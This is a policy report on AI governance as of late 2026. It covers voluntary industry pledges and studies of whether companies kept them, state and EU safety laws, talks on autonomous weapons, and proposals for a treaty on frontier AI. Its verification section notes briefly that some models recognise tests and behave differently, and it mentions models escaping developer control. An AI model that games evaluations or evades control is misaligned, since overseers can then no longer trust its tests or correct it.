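King Charles III met AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises policy discussions, then held confidential talks that led to ten principles, published on 4 December. Under these principles, as reported in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must always control it because the "stakes are ultimate". Developers must also address "potential existential risks".

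The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. This states a purpose more clearly than the summit texts do, but it is much harder to check than a promise to publish a test result, because two companies could accept it and disagree completely about which decisions it covers.

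The Dumfries House Principles involved Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon, none of which appears on the November lists. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as participants or contributors, which is not the same as a company signing a list of duties. The foundation also states that the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system", so it would be unfair to criticise them for lacking penalties.

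The king hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation", and British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Neither aim adds a deadline for companies to the principles.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Most studies of compliance compare a company's promises with what it has published. The oldest pledges they examine date from July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House on topics such as testing before release, security and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later.

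*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on public evidence that they had acted on the eight pledges. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

The companies scored lowest on security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. A company that scored zero may still have good defences that it prefers not to describe to potential thieves. A score can also be too high, because a company can publish an excellent policy that its staff ignore.

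The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so eight of the 20 signatories were missing from METR's count months after the deadline.

The deadline seems to have had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI produced only a draft that month. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. Without a fixed date, it would be hard to say whether any of these companies was late. The commitments can have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit.

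Publishing a framework is only part of the promise. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

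Companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to say which capabilities would make them pause development, although these were among their main promises in Seoul. The scores are not compliance rates, because many of the 65 criteria go beyond the commitments.

Some companies also loosened their frameworks after publishing them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, arguing that a pause would not help if others continued. The Seoul text permits such changes if the company explains them publicly. They show that a company may weaken or drop a promise that would hold it back when it expects its rivals to carry on.

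No body has authority to decide whether a company has kept the Seoul commitments, as a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for it weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments require public transparency but don't set a deadline for the report on each model.

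Broader indexes also measure safety practices that companies never promised. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, asked eight experts to grade eight companies for its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, C+, and no company scored above D on preparing for existential risks. The experts used 35 indicators, but the grades depend on their judgement of what counts as adequate, so the rankings are more informative than the exact grades.

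Disclosure may have declined. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by a Stanford-led team of researchers, gives developers up to 100 points for disclosing information about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed the criteria and the group of companies, which may explain part of the fall.

In October 2023 the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima process, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how companies apply it. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. Their reports cover topics such as risk assessment, security, transparency and governance in a common format, which makes them easier to compare than company blog posts.

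The OECD does not score the answers or check whether they are true. The framework therefore measures willingness to report more than compliance, and its participants include technology companies that do not train frontier models. Unlike the November declaration, however, it has an international organisation that collects the answers.

Together, the studies suggest that companies are better at publishing policies than at accepting limits on their future choices. The studies cannot show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior, because nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without its pledge. A company that wanted to sell to cautious customers, for example, would have tested its models anyway. Unlike the shell company experiments, most research on AI pledges also has to rely on documents the companies chose to release.

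### The dispute over shared risk limits

Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the November declaration as too weak. According to the report's summary, the declaration contains "no shared risk limits". The Seoul commitments also lack shared limits. If two companies set different thresholds, one may shelve a model that the other would release, and both will have kept their promises. A company under commercial pressure can also raise its own threshold.

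Governments knew about this gap. Their ministers had promised in Seoul to develop proposals on thresholds before the 2025 summit, but the leaders' statement contained none. In September 2026 leaders again referred to capability thresholds without saying where to set them.

The signatories' answer is partly scientific. The companies said in the Seoul commitments that their methods might change because of "the evolving state of the science", and in November they agreed to build common standards and evaluation tools that keep pace with new models. On this view, a fixed limit could soon be obsolete or rest on a test that does not measure the danger. The November text also leaves the content of safety standards to national authorities. Macron described safety as "guaranteed by everyone's commitment", which assumes that separate commitments can substitute for a shared limit.

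The scientific argument is a better reason to revise limits often than to have none. The North Sea declarations and the space agencies' debris guidelines both set figures, some of which officials later tightened.

AI is harder to limit in this way because governments have no agreed unit for the risk that a model will escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon, whereas they could measure tonnes of phosphorus or years in orbit. They could still start with procedural limits, but the November signatories adopted neither a minimum period for outside testing before release nor a deadline in hours for reporting a serious incident.

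## AI rules that are already binding or were meant to be

The frontier AI declarations are not binding, but some other AI texts have moved closer to law. Principles that the OECD adopted in 2019 shaped a European treaty, which still needs ratifications. California now legally requires the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and the EU lets developers use a voluntary code to show that they comply with its AI Act. Governments agreed on guiding principles for autonomous weapons in 2019, but in November 2026 they could not agree even to negotiate a treaty.

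### From the OECD principles to a European treaty

The OECD's May 2019 Recommendation on AI was the first intergovernmental text on the subject. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes it as a political commitment by governments to make their best efforts. Its five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. All 38 OECD members adopted it, and the G20 based its own AI principles on it.

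On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty borrows most clearly from the OECD in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that may affect physical or virtual surroundings. The OECD had added "infers" and "content" only in November 2023, so the treaty's drafters, who finished in March 2024, used the newest version. A legal analysis on LexBlog traces the definition in the EU's AI Act to the OECD as well. The OECD definition now helps determine which systems EU law covers, though a definition creates no duty by itself.

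The convention also turns several of the OECD's themes into duties. For example, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The word "maintain" means a country with suitable laws need not pass new ones. Even weaker clauses require parties to promote the reliability of AI systems only "as appropriate" and call on them, without requiring them, to set up supervised environments for testing.

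The OECD principles probably affected the treaty's wording more than the decision to write it. The Council of Europe held a conference on governing AI in February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its principles, according to Hoxtell's timeline in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). A committee of the Council then surveyed the existing soft law and concluded in December 2020 that a binding text would usefully complement it. In June 2022 the Council's governments gave a second committee a mandate to negotiate.

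### What the negotiators left out

The United States wanted the convention to cover national security, and the EU did not. According to Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, the Americans reasoned that any government could ask to join, and that limits on the use of AI for national security would keep out countries, such as China, that would not accept them. But EU governments were insisting on a security exemption in the AI Act, and they gave the European Commission no mandate to negotiate on the subject. Article 3 therefore exempts national security activities, on the understanding that governments conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions.

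The two sides switched positions on private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover these companies by default. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, because Congress had passed no general AI law and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mainly to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

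Under the compromise, each party must address the risks from private companies and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, whereas Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, calls it an opt-out. Neither term fits exactly, because a party can decline to apply the principles to companies but must still address the risks from them. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

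Technology companies were not very worried about the treaty, and their attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the committee released a full draft in July 2023. American companies expected no new regulation from it, and European companies were going to face the AI Act anyway.

The bargaining fits Raustiala's view that governments accept less demanding terms in exchange for a binding agreement. It also brought in more countries. Many EU governments preferred a treaty the United States could join over a stricter one with few members. So far the United States has only signed the treaty, and the Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order on which the American negotiating position was based.

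### One ratification out of five

The convention is not in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, lists no other ratification. The EU counts toward the five signatories but not toward the three members, because it does not belong to the Council of Europe.

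Some websites report otherwise. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, reports that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force that November. It lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but Britain and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed separately from the EU. Golpayegani and colleagues also found no ratifications as of March 2026.

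Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen of the signatories are Council members, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU country has signed on its own, so unless one does, the three ratifications have to come from these fifteen. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification on 10 January 2027, for instance, would bring it into force on 1 May.

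A wait of more than two years since the treaty opened for signature is not unusual. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime needed the same number of ratifications and took longer to get them. But entry into force would not make the AI convention enforceable. Each party must set up its own oversight and report on its progress within two years of joining, and the parties will meet to discuss problems. LexBlog considers enforcement against a party that neglects its duties very unlikely.

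The convention could become more precise later. Governments may supplement it with further instruments on specific issues, according to its preamble as reproduced by lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database. The ozone treaties developed this way, but this convention neither requires its parties to negotiate a protocol nor sets a date for one.

### How California made safety frameworks a legal duty

In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California made this a legal duty 19 months later, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it in September 2025. The act's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

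| Promise in Seoul | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Explain how the company sets and applies its thresholds, which it still chooses itself |
| Assess severe risks before deployment | Publish a summary of the assessments no later than the model's release |
| Explain changes to the framework | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
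| Do not develop or deploy a model if the risks remain too high | No general ban, but a company must follow any such promise in its own framework |

SB 53 also contains duties that the Seoul commitments lack. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also give that office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

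Under SB 53, a company that released a new covered model weeks before publishing its safety document would probably be breaking the law. The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left open whether such a delay was allowed.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, but it does not set how strict the framework must be or prevent the developer from weakening it. Suppose a developer has promised to stop training if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It would violate the law if it kept training such a model while the promise was in its framework, but it could continue if it first removed the promise and published its reasons.

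The law's link to the Seoul commitments is good but indirect. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The law thus built on a practice that the Seoul commitments had helped spread, although they did not start it. A more demanding California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The version that became law mostly required what leading companies could already do, as Guzman and Meyer would expect.

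### New York's version and the federal challenge

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version prohibited companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it.

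The 2026 amendments dropped the ban on deployment, reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and made the law similar to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states rejected a direct ban on releasing models that are too dangerous, the part of the Seoul commitments that would cost companies the most. But they made the duties to publish and report legally binding, and added incident-reporting deadlines, which the international texts lack.

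The federal government is trying to limit such state laws, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them.

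An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Congress could also strengthen the rule by extending similar duties to the whole country. If it overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, the promises would become voluntary again in the United States.

### The EU code of practice

The EU, by contrast, passed a binding law, the AI Act, before asking experts to write a voluntary code for complying with it. The Act entered into force in August 2024. As Golpayegani and colleagues point out, an EU regulation binds private companies directly, and this one also applies to companies outside the EU if their systems' results affect people there.

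The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

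The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework, define levels of risk they will not accept, and report to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta must still comply with the AI Act even though it refused to sign the code. Signatories can rely on the code to show compliance, while companies that have not signed must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply. As with Codex food standards under WTO law, following a voluntary text becomes the easiest way to satisfy a binding rule, but under the AI Act the duty falls on the companies that make the product.

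| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
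| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

The EU has by far the strongest penalties. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined €300 million. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, while the California and New York laws include no power to stop a dangerous release. But the Commission's powers began only on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short a time to judge how it will use them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not the safety duties for the most capable models.

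The Seoul commitments cannot have led to the AI Act, because EU negotiators settled its main terms in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. They may have influenced the code, which also uses a published framework with risk thresholds.

### Autonomous weapons: seven years without a treaty mandate

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm, for example, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but the principles do not prohibit any weapon.

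Talks on a stronger text moved slowly. According to a document from UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, the parties told a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the group worked on the content before governments had decided whether it would bind them. The group began revising a draft called the "rolling text" in November 2024, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists five more versions or partial revisions by the following September.

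The review conference of November 2026 was the first real chance to obtain a negotiating mandate. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a compromise of 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

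The CCW works by consensus, however, so 98 supporters could not outvote two opponents. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate shrank during the last two days:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
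3. During the night, supporters of a treaty accepted an instrument with both "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
5. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

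Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

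The Swiss have a point, because the experts' task has changed from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. But this is not a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Either the United States or Russia can block the text when the experts finish it, and again when it comes up for adoption as a protocol.

The two countries gave different reasons for their opposition. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. In the UN talks on cyber operations, however, Russia wants a new treaty and Western governments say existing law is enough. Whether governments consider existing law adequate seems to depend on what a new treaty would restrict.

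The consensus rule kept the majority from starting negotiations in this forum, but changing the rule would not bring the United States and Russia into a treaty. Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which Russia and the United States never joined.

### Results of the four-part test

| Nonbinding text | Duty in force? | Traceable to the text? | Can a body impose a consequence? | Covers the main holders? | Outcome |
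|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019), through the AI convention | No, one ratification of five | Yes for the definition, partly for the principles | No | No; the United States has only signed, and China is absent | None so far |
| Seoul framework promise (2024), through SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, through company practice | Yes | Leading American developers, but hardly any Chinese ones | Partial |
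| The same promise, through the RAISE Act | Not until January 2027 | Yes, through company practice and SB 53 | Yes, once in force | The same | None so far |
| EU code of practice (2025), through the AI Act | Yes, under the Act | Yes, as a way to comply with the Act | Yes, since August 2026 | Developers that offer models in the EU | Partial |
| Principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | No | No binding text exists | No | No; the United States and Russia oppose a treaty mandate | None |

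## Whether frontier AI declarations can follow the same path

No international body has a mandate to draft a treaty on the safety of frontier AI, although some governments and researchers want such a treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention deals mainly with human rights and exempts national security. But within two days in September 2026, Singapore suggested a global framework convention at the UN, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Supporters often cite the ozone agreements of the 1980s as a model. Sceptics doubt that the leading powers would join, that anyone could verify compliance or that diplomats could keep up with the technology.

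### Singapore's proposal

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he considered it too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He wanted testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework in his UN speech.

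Balakrishnan suggested that AI may need its own international institution and cited the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. States mostly follow the ITU's rules on radio frequencies because interference would disrupt their own signals. The IAEA, by contrast, sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, which some have tried to do. A common format for reporting test results could work like an ITU standard. A limit on dangerous training would need something closer to the IAEA, because a developer could gain by secretly breaking it.

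For now this is one minister's suggestion. To start negotiations, the General Assembly would have to create a drafting committee, as it did for cybercrime in 2019.

### How the ozone treaties worked in two steps

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas assess whether a framework convention followed by protocols would suit AI. The ozone treaties are the best-known success of this two-step model.

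In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 governments still disagreed about limits on CFCs, so they made a treaty that didn't set any.

| Date | Step | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research, exchange of information and "appropriate measures", with no limit on any chemical |
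| March 1985 | Resolution at the same conference | Talks on a CFC protocol, with a conference in 1987 if possible |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A freeze on consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then a 50% cut by 1998 |
| January 1989 | Protocol enters into force | The freeze began that July |
| June 1990 | First adjustment, in London | An end to these CFCs by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Second adjustment, in Copenhagen | An end by 1996 in developed countries |

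Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. They had not yet proved the cause when delegates met in Montreal, but governments already had a mandate and a deadline when the discovery came.

Two clauses did much to make the protocol effective. The first allowed it to enter into force only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had joined, so the main users could not leave the burden to others. The second let the parties tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. Such an adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice, without ratification, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify.

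An AI convention could copy both clauses. It might begin with duties to report incidents and share research. A later protocol would limit training and take effect once countries that together host two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity had joined. The United States almost certainly hosts more than a third, so it could block the protocol by not joining, but other countries would not have to limit their own training while the United States stayed out.

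A framework convention may never lead to a binding protocol, or the countries that matter most may not join the protocol. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets entered into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Villalobos and Maas accept that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but specific duties from the start on issues where governments already agree. For frontier AI, incident reporting looks like the best candidate for such a duty, because California and the EU already require it of companies.

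Villalobos and Maas also criticise many proposals for new AI institutions for relying on superficial analogies with existing ones. One weakness of the ozone comparison is that AI developers can't yet prove they have an equivalent to CFC substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a model that performs as well as its rivals and is demonstrably safer.

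### Caps on computing power and how to end them

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems and require audits. Several later proposals base the threshold on computing power, because inspectors could count chips and operations, while governments have no agreed measure of dangerous capability.

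A cap raises the question of when to lift it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for an answer in existing treaties, including the main nuclear agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Finke also compares several options for AI.

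| When to relax the cap | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never, unless all parties agree | Nobody can dispute what the rule is | The cap may outlast the danger |
| After a fixed term, followed by a vote | Easy to verify and familiar from other treaties | Developers can spend the term preparing to expand |
| When an expert council finds that the risk has fallen | Tracks the danger itself | Governments may disagree with the council, and companies have reason to influence it |

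Finke recommends combining the last two rows. The cap would last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start of that period, would specify the conditions for relaxing it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a member would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

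The proposal would raise the cap in stages. But Finke acknowledges that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a low cap. Suppose that, each year, developers need only a quarter of the previous year's computation to reach a given level of capability. After three years they would need one sixty-fourth, so a cap that started at 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^24 to hold capability at its original level. If the members could not agree on a change, the cap would restrain capability less each year.

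Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign, and that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. These assumptions remove most of the political difficulty. As evidence for the shared fear, Finke cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading AI figures in the United States and China, but executives and scientists can't commit their governments.

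### The US–China dialogue and its November round

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of that discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Less than a week later, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and said they would hold another round of dialogue in November.

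Neither government said what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, still found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

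For the next round, Bessent wanted to discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. For the same round, the post proposed a common scale for grading risks and detailed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and with what consequences for failing to report. These rules would supply much of the precision and enforcement that the September announcement lacked.

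Trump and Xi's one-hour meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced much less. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the next day that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he first said the pledge covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered only major operations. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account has Xi calling for human control of the technology but mentions no specific safety mechanism. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

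The separate round of dialogue may not have happened. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, described it as still due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A communication channel can still lead to binding duties. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Eight years later, they signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both sides already knew what a nuclear detonation was, whereas an AI agreement would first have to define the incidents it covers.

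The AI dialogue also depends on US-China relations, which could quickly worsen. It began within the trade talks, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. He sees the emphasis on contact between officials as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" instead of leaving it to the two leaders (quoted in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

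### The United Nations and the two powers

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A bilateral agreement on incident warnings could fit both positions, but a UN convention would require the United States to change its position.

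The UN already has two bodies that could do preparatory work for binding AI rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

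The ozone treaties also rely on expert panels, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol must review their limits at least every four years in light of the experts' findings. The AI panel is not attached to any treaty. Its reports could still narrow the considerable disagreements about the facts. The Straits Times has reported that UN AI experts warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about the risks, whereas Finke's cap depends on governments taking the prospect of catastrophe very seriously.

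### The missing signatures

Neither the United States nor China signed the September call for control of frontier models or the November declaration in Paris. Their absence is a nearly decisive objection to a cap on training, because the two countries could carry on while everyone else stopped. It matters less for rules on products, because European governments can require tests of any model on sale in Europe, just as they restricted their own waste exports without American agreement.

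Past holdouts have also changed their minds. The United States resisted a space treaty in 1961 but proposed one in 1966, when it feared losing the race to the Moon. American models now lead Chinese ones by about seven months, according to an estimate Finke cites. A smaller lead might make Washington more interested in mutual limits, but it could also make both governments compete harder.

California might be able to act where the federal government is reluctant to. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could go first, building trust and a framework for cooperation that others could later adopt. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and California would need the consent of Congress to make a binding agreement with a foreign government. It could more easily exchange information with Chinese officials or pass more laws of its own.

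### Verification and the supply of chips

In 1963 the superpowers could not agree on inspections to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, so they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. An AI treaty could similarly start with the largest training runs, which need huge data centres that are hard to hide.

Researchers have suggested ways to check what happens inside them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system with three parts:

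- Chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model's weights.
- The developer keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors repeat parts of it to confirm that it would produce those weights.
- Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can secretly assemble a large cluster.

Some researchers whom Finke cites go further and propose designs in which each signatory would hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt it by withholding them. This would make a treaty enforceable without a court. But few governments would let a rival switch off computers that their hospitals or armed forces might be using, and Finke's recommendation does not depend on such a system.

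AI raises some verification problems that nuclear weapons do not. Nuclear inspectors look for a few materials that are hard to make, whereas AI inspectors could confirm how much computation went into a model and still not know what it can do. Developers keep improving models after the main training run, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently. Someone who steals a model can also copy it in hours. Verification is therefore most promising for limits on large training runs and least promising for commitments about a model's behaviour.

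The concentration of chip production makes it easier to turn frontier AI declarations into enforceable rules. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can supply. The CFC industry was also concentrated, and DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

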